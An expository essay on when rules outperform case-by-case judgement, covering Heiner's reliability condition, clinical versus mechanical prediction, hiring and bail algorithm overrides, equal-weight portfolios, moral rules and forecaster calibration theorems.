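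The tolerance limit also depends on what else the agent can do, because g and ℓ are measured relative to its other actions. Suppose the second investor buys insurance that pays her 2 units in a fall if she still holds her shares. Selling before a fall now gains her only 8 units more than holding on. The limit rises to 9 × 5/8 ≈ 5.6, and she should stop selling too, although her judgement is as good as before. An agent therefore can't test each action separately and bar every one that fails, because barring one may change the result for the others.

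### The urge to act as evidence

The first investor sells 260 times in 1,000 months, and the market is about to fall 80 of those times. When she feels moved to sell, the probability of a fall is 80/260, or about 31%. Selling breaks even when the probability p of a fall satisfies 10p = 5(1 − p), so p = 1/3. Her urge to sell is therefore not quite reliable enough to justify selling. For the second investor, the probability is 80/215, or about 37%, which is high enough.

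This comparison is the reliability condition in another form. An agent should keep an action if

πr / [πr + (1 − π)w] > ℓ / (g + ℓ).

The left side is the probability that the time is right, given that the agent feels moved to act. The right side is the probability at which acting breaks even. We can also compare them as odds. Before the investor consults her feelings, the odds of a fall are 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies these odds by the reliability ratio, so her urge to sell raises them to 4 to 9. The break-even odds are 1 to 2, or 4.5 to 9.

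Barring the action therefore maximises expected utility too, but in the choice of a rule rather than of a single act. The investor treats her inclination to sell as evidence and considers how reliable it is. After reading the news one morning, she may think a fall is 60% likely, and a naive maximiser would then sell. Judging by her record, a fall follows such mornings only 31% of the time. If her estimates were calibrated, she would have put the chance at 31% from the start and kept her shares without needing a rule. The bar helps an agent who cannot make this correction on the spot or would not stick to it.

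In *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior*, Vanberg (2007) describes the choice between judging each case and following a rule as a balance between two imperfections. An agent that judges each case will sometimes choose wrongly, and an agent that follows a rule will miss some "preferred exceptions", cases where it would have done better to break the rule. An agent can apply simple rules more reliably than complicated ones, but simple rules usually have more of these exceptions.

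A complete bar may also be cruder than necessary. The condition takes r and w as given, but an agent can often change both by demanding stronger signs before it acts. Most warning systems use a threshold in this way to turn a continuous signal into a yes or a no, and a lower threshold means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, as Ugarov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*. Suppose the first investor sells only when she is very alarmed. She might then anticipate only 50 of the 100 falls but sell in only 45 of the other 900 months. Her reliability ratio rises to 10, and her average changes from −0.1 to (500 − 225) / 1,000 = +0.275. She now does better than the second investor did with the looser threshold.

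She should therefore bar selling altogether only if a fall follows even her strongest alarms less than a third of the time, or if she can't hold herself to the stricter threshold. The second is a real risk, because an anxious investor may feel thoroughly alarmed fairly often.

People can also agree about the error rates but disagree about the limit. Ugarov and colleagues cite the US Preventive Services Task Force's guidelines on cancer screening, which expert groups often dispute, largely because they differ in how they weigh the harm of missing an early cancer against the harm of unnecessary treatment. In Heiner's terms, they disagree about ℓ/g. Better tests would not settle that disagreement, though a good enough test would make it matter less.

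### Errors at more than one step

The investor may make mistakes because her information is bad or because she uses good information badly. Araki separates these causes by giving each its own reliability ratio. Suppose an adviser warns the investor before 90% of falls and in 10% of other months. The adviser's ratio is then 9. If the investor sells in 90% of the months with a warning and in 10% of those without one, her ratio is also 9. Each ratio is twice the tolerance limit of 4.5.

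The two combine badly. Before a fall, the investor sells with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, either by heeding a correct warning or by selling without one. In other months she sells with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, either by heeding a false warning or by selling without one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 4.6, barely above the limit. She gains 0.01 per month, compared with 0.45 if she sold exactly when the adviser warned her. If the warnings also had to pass through an assistant as fallible as she is, the ratio would fall to 3.1 and she would lose 0.34 per month.

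Araki extends the formula to chains of any length, such as the levels of a company that a report passes through before reaching the person who decides. Fallible interpreters can't make the combined ratio higher than that of the original message. An organisation may therefore have reason to bar an action that each of its members, acting alone on the same information, could use well.

In his later work, Heiner concluded that a limited agent would lose useful information if it used only what it could handle without mistakes. A message that tracks the world more closely also tends to be more complex and harder to read. Araki reports Heiner's proof that, under certain conditions, the combined reliability first rises with complexity, then peaks and declines. At the peak, the agent already makes some mistakes, and beyond it, more information makes the agent's choices worse.

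### Whether uncertainty makes behaviour predictable

The title of Heiner's article refers to a claim about why people behave in regular ways. Economists usually explained regular behaviour by supposing that people optimise. Heiner pointed out that a perfectly informed optimiser would respond to every small change in its circumstances, and so be very hard to predict. Imperfect agents have a smaller repertoire, the set of actions they allow themselves, and fall into patterns that are easier to recognise.

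The condition bars actions for rare occasions first. If the market fell in only one month out of a hundred, the investor's tolerance limit would rise from 4.5 to 49.5, and hardly anyone could meet it. A long list of options also raises the limit. If each of n actions is equally likely to be the right one, and a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the limit for each is n − 1. An agent with fifty options would then need to be 49 times as likely to take an action at the right time as at the wrong time.

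Heiner concluded that greater uncertainty makes repertoires smaller and behaviour more predictable. He thought this could explain behaviour that economists had considered anomalous, such as businesses' slow response to infrequent shocks, and institutions that make people's dealings with one another more regular.

Older writers such as Max Weber, Joseph Schumpeter and Thorstein Veblen held nearly the opposite view, that predictable behaviour comes from habits people form when their environment hardly changes. Langlois and Miceli (1991) tried to reconcile the two views in *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior*. Their model has two possible states of the world, one specialised action for each state, and a general-purpose action that has a moderate payoff in both. One reprint of the paper omits the r from the left side of the reliability condition.

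We can picture the agent as a farmer. Rice pays 3 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and millet pays 3 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. A hardy crop pays 2 in either. At sowing time the farmer sees signs of the coming season, and she can plant whichever specialised crop they favour. Her average payoff depends on how often years are wet and on how often she reads the signs correctly:

| Way of choosing | Half of years wet | 75% wet | 95% wet |
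|---|---|---|---|
| Always rice | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.85 |
| Always the hardy crop | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Follow the signs, right 80% of the time | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Follow the signs, right 60% of the time | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

A farmer who reads the signs correctly 80% of the time should follow them in the first two climates and always plant rice in the third. Her behaviour is predictable only when the weather is predictable, as the older writers would have expected. A farmer who is right 60% of the time should follow a rule in every climate, always planting rice if 75% or more of years are wet and always planting the hardy crop if wet and dry years are equally common.

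More uncertainty therefore moves the less skilled farmer from a specialised crop to a general-purpose one. It does not make her more predictable, since she was fully predictable already. Langlois and Miceli distinguish two kinds of flexibility. A farmer who switches crops in response to the signs has *action flexibility*, and a crop that does tolerably well in any weather has *state flexibility*. Heiner's claim that uncertainty reduces flexibility is about action flexibility, while economists' older observation that uncertainty encourages flexibility is about state flexibility, so both can be true. A farmer who chooses state flexibility gives up the higher yields of a specialised crop.

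The model also covers the decision to investigate. If the farmer can buy a perfect forecast for c, she gets 3 − c every year. Compared with following the signs, the forecast is worth up to 0.6 if she is right 80% of the time, and up to 1.2 if she is right 60% of the time. Buying better information may thus be better for an unreliable agent than either acting on its judgement or barring the action.

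### The objection from perception

Heiner's claim looks weaker if we remove the hardy crop and hold the farmer's skill constant. She then does better by following the signs than by always planting rice if she is right more often than years are wet. Heiner's condition for keeping millet in her repertoire gives the same answer. If she is right 80% of the time, she should always plant rice when 95% of years are wet but switch between crops when only half are, so greater uncertainty makes her behaviour less predictable.

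Langlois and Miceli point out that Heiner did not hold skill constant. He assumed that a more volatile environment is also harder to read, so r falls as uncertainty grows. In his theory, r depends on both the environment and the agent's powers of perception, while π depends only on the environment. In a 1985 comment, Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam argued, according to Langlois and Miceli, that π should depend on perception too. That would complicate the theory considerably, because a change in perception would move the tolerance limit as well as the reliability ratio, and a fall in the ratio would no longer be enough to show that the agent should give up an action.

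The objection has some force if "the right time" means when an act is best given what the agent can observe, because the right time would then differ between agents who perceive differently. It has less force if the right time depends only on what the world is like, as in the farmer's case, where it depends on the rainfall and not on the farmer's eyesight.

Langlois and Miceli kept Heiner's assumption to examine his argument on its own terms, and found that it still did not guarantee his conclusion. Suppose the farmer reads the signs correctly 97% of the time in a climate where 95% of years are wet, 60% of the time where 70% are wet, and 55% of the time where half are wet. She should follow the signs in the first climate, always plant rice in the second, and follow the signs in the third. Uncertainty grows and her skill declines at each step, as Heiner assumed, but her behaviour becomes predictable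 and then unpredictable again.

They thought a different pattern was more typical, in which behaviour is predictable in a stable environment, flexible at middling levels of uncertainty, and predictable again when the environment becomes too hard to read. With only two crops, though, a farmer would reach the last stage only if she read the signs less accurately than a coin toss. When half of all years are wet, always planting rice is right half the time, so following the signs is worse only if she reads them correctly less than half the time. In that case she could profit by planting the opposite of what they suggest. Once the hardy crop is available, she should stop following the signs as soon as her accuracy falls below two thirds, which could easily happen. Heiner's effect is therefore most plausible where the agent has a tolerable fallback that doesn't depend on its judgement, such as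 the investor's option of holding on to her shares.

### How an agent could know its own reliability

The investor can apply Heiner's condition only if she knows something about her own errors. Vanberg thinks this is a problem for any theory that recommends rules to agents of limited ability, because the limits that make rules useful also prevent such agents from judging reliably which rules are good. He thinks judging rules is even harder than judging single acts, because there are unlimited possible rules and each has to be assessed by its results over a long time. People also cannot decide to stop deliberating as they can decide to sell a share, because following a rule is largely a matter of habit.

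He answers that nobody has to make the calculation. Biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning preserve practices that have worked and discard those that have not. Araki similarly concludes that an agent does not know when or how to satisfy the reliability condition, and that its best strategy is to evolve. Langlois adds that agents with too many actions in their repertoires should tend to lose resources to others or learn to imitate them, though he warns that such arguments need the usual caution.

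The caution seems warranted. Vanberg himself doubts Milton Friedman's argument that competition makes firms behave as if they maximised profits, because real markets may not select strongly enough. The same doubt applies to the claim that selection gives agents the right repertoire. Selection also works on past results, so it may leave an agent with habits suited to an environment that no longer exists.

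An agent can check for itself with less information than the reliability condition suggests. To estimate r, the investor would have to count the falls she failed to anticipate as well as those she did. But to make the comparison based on her urge to sell, she needs only the share of her sales that came just before a fall, and the gain and loss that set the break-even point at one third.

Even this may take a long time to establish. Her true share is 31%, and she would need about 1,300 sales for the gap between that and one third to reach twice the typical sampling error. At 260 sales per 1,000 months, that would take more than 400 years. If only 10% of her sales came before a fall, a few dozen sales would show that she should stop. After barring herself from selling, she can continue the record by noting each time she would have sold.

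## Rules and case-by-case judgement compared in practice

The investor who doubts her urge to sell might need centuries of her own sales to learn whether to trust it. Researchers can get an answer sooner by comparing many people's decisions in similar cases with how a fixed rule would have done. Psychologists began doing this in the mid-twentieth century for predictions about patients and prisoners, and economists have since done it for hiring, bail and investment. The rule usually did at least as well as the judgement or calculation it was compared with. Some people did better than the rule, though, and the reasons people did better or worse differ between fields.

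### Equations and clinicians

A psychologist predicting whether a patient will relapse can combine the facts of the case in two ways. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them the clinical and the mechanical method. The clinical method relies on informal reflection, sometimes after a discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both can use the same test scores, interview ratings and life history, so a comparison can show which method uses the information better.

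Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, William Grove and four colleagues found it about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they analysed the data, the mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinical method in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The mechanical method is therefore a fairly safe choice, but a clinician who ignores it will often do about as well.

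One reason for the equation's advantage is its consistency. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' outcomes. A clinician has no bias and knows every fact the equation uses. On average she gives each fact the same weight as the equation does, but she gives it a little more on some days and less on others. If this variation makes the variance of her predictions 50% greater than the equation's, their correlation with outcomes falls to 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41.

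Paul Meehl, who started the debate in the 1950s, also gave the best-known example of a case where a person should overrule the equation. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but a sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

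The broken leg is an easy case because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious, but many weaker facts feel just as decisive. Suppose an equation is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician may overrule it. She spots half of its 20 errors, but she also overrules it in 15% of the 80 cases where it is right. She corrects 10 predictions and spoils 12, so accuracy falls to 78%. To improve on the equation, she would have to be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one, which is Heiner's reliability condition applied to overrides. If the equation were right 90% of the time, she would have to be more than nine times as likely, so the more accurate the equation, the more selective she must be. A clinician who overrules only for something like a broken leg will hardly ever spoil a correct prediction, so she can improve on the equation even if she misses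 most of its errors.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

A manager who overrules a hiring formula often knows something the formula leaves out, because she has met the applicant. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied whether managers used such knowledge well at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. At different times, the firms' offices introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

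The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Half left within about 99 days, by which time the firms had paid for several weeks of training. Across nearly 266,000 hires, and adjusting for differences between places and periods, workers hired after their office introduced the test stayed just over 25% longer than those hired earlier. So the test contained useful information, and at least some managers acted on it.

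Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or a green one. Among the 445 managers in the data, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had workers who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with other managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good evidence that the test was wrong, those who made more exceptions should have had workers who stayed longer. Many of the exceptions must therefore have come from bias or mistaken beliefs.

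This was not an experiment. The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would seem to have made an exception. The pattern remained, however, when the analysis kept only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. A more direct check compared applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month with those hired before them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference too small to be sure of.

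Managers might also have preferred better workers even if those workers left sooner. The firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and it was no higher among workers hired by managers who made many exceptions.

These results don't prove that a firm should forbid exceptions altogether, because the study compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer and had no group that always followed the test. Managers who rarely overrule the test may be right when they do. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could cap the number of exceptions or give managers more feedback, but they warn that limits might demoralise managers and that some managers have valuable information.

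The managers in this study had few chances to learn, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. The work was also simple and individual, which makes it easy to test for. Hoffman and colleagues point to other research suggesting that judgement is more useful in skilled work. For example, expert reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals contain information about quality that is missing from CVs and other measurable facts.

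### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

In many American courts, the law gives bail judges one main task, which is to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for about the riskiest 16% and release for everyone else. The judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

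Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because comparing misconduct rates directly would favor strict judges, who have less misconduct simply because they release fewer people. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-risk defendants had spent the period in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and others released fewer. Extrapolating from the relation between release and misconduct across judges gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if all of these defendants had gone free. Without this extrapolation, the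 data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' disagreements with the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had tossed a coin to choose their overrides. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm made decisions that were both fairer and more accurate. The results were similar for violent crime alone and for a measure that weighted offences by their social cost, so the judges were probably not just accepting more minor misconduct to prevent serious misconduct.

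Both groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the facts available to everyone. The better judges outperformed this model of their decisions, so something outside those facts was helping them. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, much like the clinician whose weights vary from day to day.

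The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings noted by the pretrial officer. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

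A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The best judges resembled the rest in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Judges' records are also unreliable evidence of who is best, because a typical judge in the study released only about 500 defendants. If about 16% of these commit misconduct, chance alone typically shifts her rate by about 1.6 percentage points up or down, which is a large error when the average effect of overrides is only 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but generally not whether a particular judge did. These findings still held in the version they published in a journal in 2025.

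Judges may not use an algorithm better when the stakes are higher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon after the vote.

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge may be blamed less for releasing a defendant who then commits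 a crime if the algorithm had recommended release.

Angelova and colleagues summarise medical evidence for both rules and case-by-case judgement. A 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, found that differences between patients did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to treat their own families well, so some of these departures may reflect expertise. In a 2023 study of radiologists, an algorithm's predictions improved decisions on average only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's background. Even people who have a good formula may combine it badly with what they know.

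### Equal weights and optimised portfolios

Investors whose choices are perfectly consistent can still do worse than those who follow a simple rule. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between average return and risk, with risk measured by the variance of returns. His method requires the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices. A simpler method, the 1/N rule, is to put an equal share of the money in each asset, which requires no estimates. A version of this rule appears in the Talmud, where a rabbi advises dividing one's wealth equally among land, merchandise and cash.

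DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared the rule with 14 models of optimal investment on seven sets of monthly returns. In most of their tests, each model used the previous 120 months to choose its portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and chose again. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A higher ratio means more reward for the same risk. The table shows the results for Markowitz's method without any correction for estimation error:

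| Assets | Best fixed weights in hindsight | Equal weights | Markowitz's method on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| National stock markets | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four factors | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

The first column of results shows that an investor who knew the true averages and covariances could have at least doubled the equal-weight ratio in two of these three cases. But an investor who had to estimate them did worse than the equal-weight rule in all three.

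DeMiguel and colleagues explain the reason with two assets that are nearly identical. Both return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%. Markowitz's method makes each weight proportional to the asset's own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's:

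- for the first asset, 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08;
- for the second asset, 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

These add up to 0.17, so the method puts 1.08/0.17 ≈ 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The investor expects a return of about 14.4%. She actually gets 8%, the same as with equal weights, and her standard deviation rises from 20% to 26%. This is an acute form of the optimiser's curse, because the method treats errors in the estimates as real differences between the assets.

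An error of one percentage point is small by stock market standards. If returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, the average over ten years typically differs from the true average by 20/√10 ≈ 6.3 percentage points. Even after fifty years the typical error is 2.8 points. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, in conditions like those of the US market, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50 assets.

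The other models were designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors, for example by pulling extreme estimates towards the average or forbidding negative weights. None was consistently better than the 1/N rule. The model with the best Sharpe ratios minimised risk without using expected returns or allowing negative weights. So it helped to leave out estimates of expected returns, which had the largest errors. Optimisation also did relatively well on the data set with only three assets, where there is less to estimate and equal weights spread the risk less effectively.

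Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived a formula that makes the comparison easier to follow. Let S be the highest Sharpe ratio that anyone could achieve, and let η be the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. When both numbers are large, Markowitz's method achieves a fraction of S equal to about

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)].

With 25 assets and ten years of monthly data, η = 25/120 ≈ 0.21. If the monthly S is 0.144, close to that of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, the method achieves about 27% of the best possible ratio. With fifty years of data, it achieves about 57%. Equal weights might plausibly achieve 85%, however much data there is.

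Yuan and Zhou also showed that the equal-weight rule can do so well because it suits the structure of some markets. If a single common factor, such as the state of the whole market, drives the returns of all assets, and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, then equal weights approach the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. The rule can fall well short in a market with several important factors, which is probably a better description of American shares. Yuan and Zhou found that investors could improve on the rule by mixing it with an estimated portfolio when there were few assets. With many assets, it helped to mix in portfolios built from known pricing anomalies or by machine learning, provided that these stayed profitable, which is not guaranteed.

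*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that equal weights had looked superior to optimised portfolios only because researchers predicted returns from short recent samples, which often gave implausible results. With longer samples, or even with simple but plausible assumptions, the paper's optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights on new data. Kritzman and colleagues repeated the argument in 2025, adding that anyone who prefers equal weights is treating all information about returns and risks as worthless.

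That last charge is too strong, at least against DeMiguel and colleagues, who wrote that they were using the rule as a benchmark, not recommending it. The two sides are also closer on the main point than they sound, since both think optimisation fails when investors take short-run averages at face value. An investor who replaces those averages with plausible assumptions is also choosing to ignore some of her data, though less than if she followed the 1/N rule.

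Studies disagree about whether more historical data is enough for the models to beat equal weights. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. They also let the models use all the data available at each date instead of a fixed window. This reduced trading, but no model consistently beat equal weights. More models beat equal weights in particular cases than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets.

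Which method does better can even depend on the measure. For the US shares grouped by size and value, Markowitz's uncorrected method now had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weights. But the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio was 0.34% a month for Markowitz's method and 0.80% for equal weights. The Sharpe ratio does not reflect how much risk an investor bears in total, which can be a lot with an optimised portfolio. The finding that no model wins in every case also doesn't show that the rule does. An investor who knew beforehand which model suited her assets could beat the rule, but so far researchers have mostly identified such models afterwards.

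### Moral rules and rare decisions

Many decisions that people make by moral rules, such as whether to break a promise or harm one person to save others, lack the long series of similar cases with recorded results that hiring, bail and investment produce. In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), the psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued that their colleagues had been too quick to treat such rules as a source of error. They wrote that calculating costs and benefits may give the best results in the very narrow range of cases where people can foresee the consequences clearly, but that elsewhere it is far from clear that people who calculate do better.

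Much of the research that Bennis and colleagues criticised used imaginary cases. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000. Refusing the vaccine would result in five more deaths per 10,000 children. Some people still oppose it because they would rather let harm happen than cause it, which psychologists call omission bias. *Moral rules* (2011), a blog post critical of Bennis and colleagues, uses vaccination as an example of how such judgements lead to more harm.

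Participants in an experiment have to accept the figures, but a real parent may doubt them, which gives Bennis and colleagues' argument some force. Doubt alone does not favour refusing, however, because the vaccine may be either safer or more dangerous than estimated. Somebody who defends the rule "never cause harm" by its results therefore needs evidence that the estimates are biased or that such calculations generally tend to go wrong. The hiring and bail studies measured such tendencies, but the experiments on moral judgement did not, because the experimenters made up the consequences.

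Three replies appeared with the article. Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene, in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), accepted many of its specific criticisms but called its conclusions potentially dangerous. They thought that the article had misrepresented cost-benefit analysis and that its good advice would help people calculate better. Barry Schwartz, in *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), was more sceptical of calculation. It is supposed to work best in a closed world, where the decision maker has listed everything that matters. Schwartz argued that decisions, moral or not, almost never meet this condition, and that calculating when they don't often "substitutes counting for thinking".

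Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell doubted that the people in the experiments were trying to get the best results. According to *Situated Social Identities Constrain Morally Defensible Choices* (2010), most people want above all to give answers they can defend, and to appear both open to evidence and firm in their principles. If so, their answers reveal little about which method they would use when the consequences were real. Bennis, Medin and Bartels responded in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, where they discussed how people could learn from experience under each way of deciding. This question matters because neither side had compared the actual results of people who calculate with those of people who follow moral rules.

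Even where results are on record, an average over ordinary cases can mislead about rare ones. Suppose a rule does better than judgement by 1 unit in 999 of 1,000 cases, but worse by 2,000 units in the remaining one, a broken-leg case with terrible consequences. Judgement is then better by about 1 unit per case on average. But a study of 500 cases has a 61% chance of including no such case, and the rule would then do better in every case studied.

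## Whether an agent can discover that it predicts badly

Researchers compared the decisions of judges, managers and investors with rules, using records that no single judge or manager had. An agent that wonders whether to trust its own estimates has to start from those estimates, and according to them, maximising expected utility always looks best.

### Why maximising looks best from the inside

Let e be the information an agent has when it chooses, and let P(e) be the probability the agent gives to receiving e. Let U(a | e) be the expected utility of act a given e, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. Let m(e) be the maximiser's choice and r(e) the choice of any other policy that uses the same information or less.

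1. For every e, U(m(e) | e) ≥ U(r(e) | e), because m(e) is by definition the act with the highest expected utility.
2. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over every e gives Σ P(e) U(m(e) | e) ≥ Σ P(e) U(r(e) | e).

The two sums are the policy values that the agent expects from maximising and from following the rule. The doctor who gives the drug a 90% chance of a cure must therefore think that always prescribing the older treatment would lose 20 points per patient. At the true cure rate for severe cases, the rule gains 10 points per patient, but she cannot derive that figure from her own probabilities.

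The proof assumes that calculating takes no time or effort, that other people respond to the act and not to the policy behind it, and that the agent will choose later by the probabilities it has now, updated on e. People often have reason to doubt the last assumption. The investor feels 60% sure of a fall on some mornings, but she can know the evening before that a fall follows only 31% of such mornings. By her evening probabilities, following the rule against selling is better than acting on the next morning's estimate.

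She then violates the principle that Bas van Fraassen called Reflection, which requires that her probability for A, supposing she will later give A probability n, should be n. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, gives a good reason to violate it, since she might expect to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly. But he notes that many philosophers accept the same principle for present beliefs. It is odd to think "a fall is 60% likely, and 60% is too high", because someone who thought 60% too high would already have a lower figure. So an agent cannot, at any one moment, both hold its probabilities and judge by them that a rule would do better.

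### Dawid's theorem

One might hope that a long run of bad forecasts would break this circle. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a theorem that seems to rule this out. He imagined a weather forecaster who each day states a probability of rain for the next day, and he made three assumptions:

- The forecaster starts with one coherent probability distribution over everything she might ever observe, and all her forecasts follow from it by updating on what she has learnt.
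- She learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and she forgets nothing.
- A tester may pick any set of days on which to check her, but must decide whether to include a day before its outcome is known.

The forecaster then gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, meaning that the gap between her average forecast and the actual frequency of rain will shrink to zero as the test set grows without limit. This holds whether the test set is the days on which she forecast about 30%, Sundays, or the days on which she felt like overruling a formula.

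Suppose rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and a day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero each day, whatever happened before. The variance of each error is at most ¼, so the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That limit is 5 percentage points after 100 forecasts and half a point after 10,000. Dawid's full proof shows that the average error also stays near zero once it gets there.

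None of these assumptions requires the forecasts to be good. Suppose the forecaster also states a median for each day's highest temperature, a figure she thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. On 80 of the first 100 days, the temperature exceeds her median. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was below one in a billion. Yet by definition she still gives tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding the median she now states. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence against her. She is incoherent if she decides to correct her stated probabilities in the light of her record.

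Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence because he accepted a version of what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to anything one seriously considers possible. Few realistic forecasters consider their own miscalibration impossible. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less troubled. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, he pointed out that nobody could meet the first two assumptions, since the forecaster would have to foresee every future meteorological theory and decide in advance how much each would influence her.

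### Weather that defeats the forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful but possible that some coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can be. In his counterexample, the weather depends on the forecast. If the forecast probability of rain is x, the true probability is x + ½ when x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is higher. Rain then follows 80% of the forecasts of 30% and 20% of the forecasts of 80%. No value of x matches its true probability, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every level she uses.

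Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, went further, arguing that such failures are the normal case. He used a game in which two players take turns writing out stretches of weather of any length. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated. On each of her turns, the second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error exceeds 25 percentage points either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the other days. She can do this however long the first player's last stretch was, so the error never settles at zero. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *meagre*, a precise sense of "negligibly small", if the second player can always keep the result out of it. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set.

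In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot concluded that coherent agents must be certain of success at some tasks even though they know they would fail on most possible sequences ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He called this a real liability for the theory because it forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

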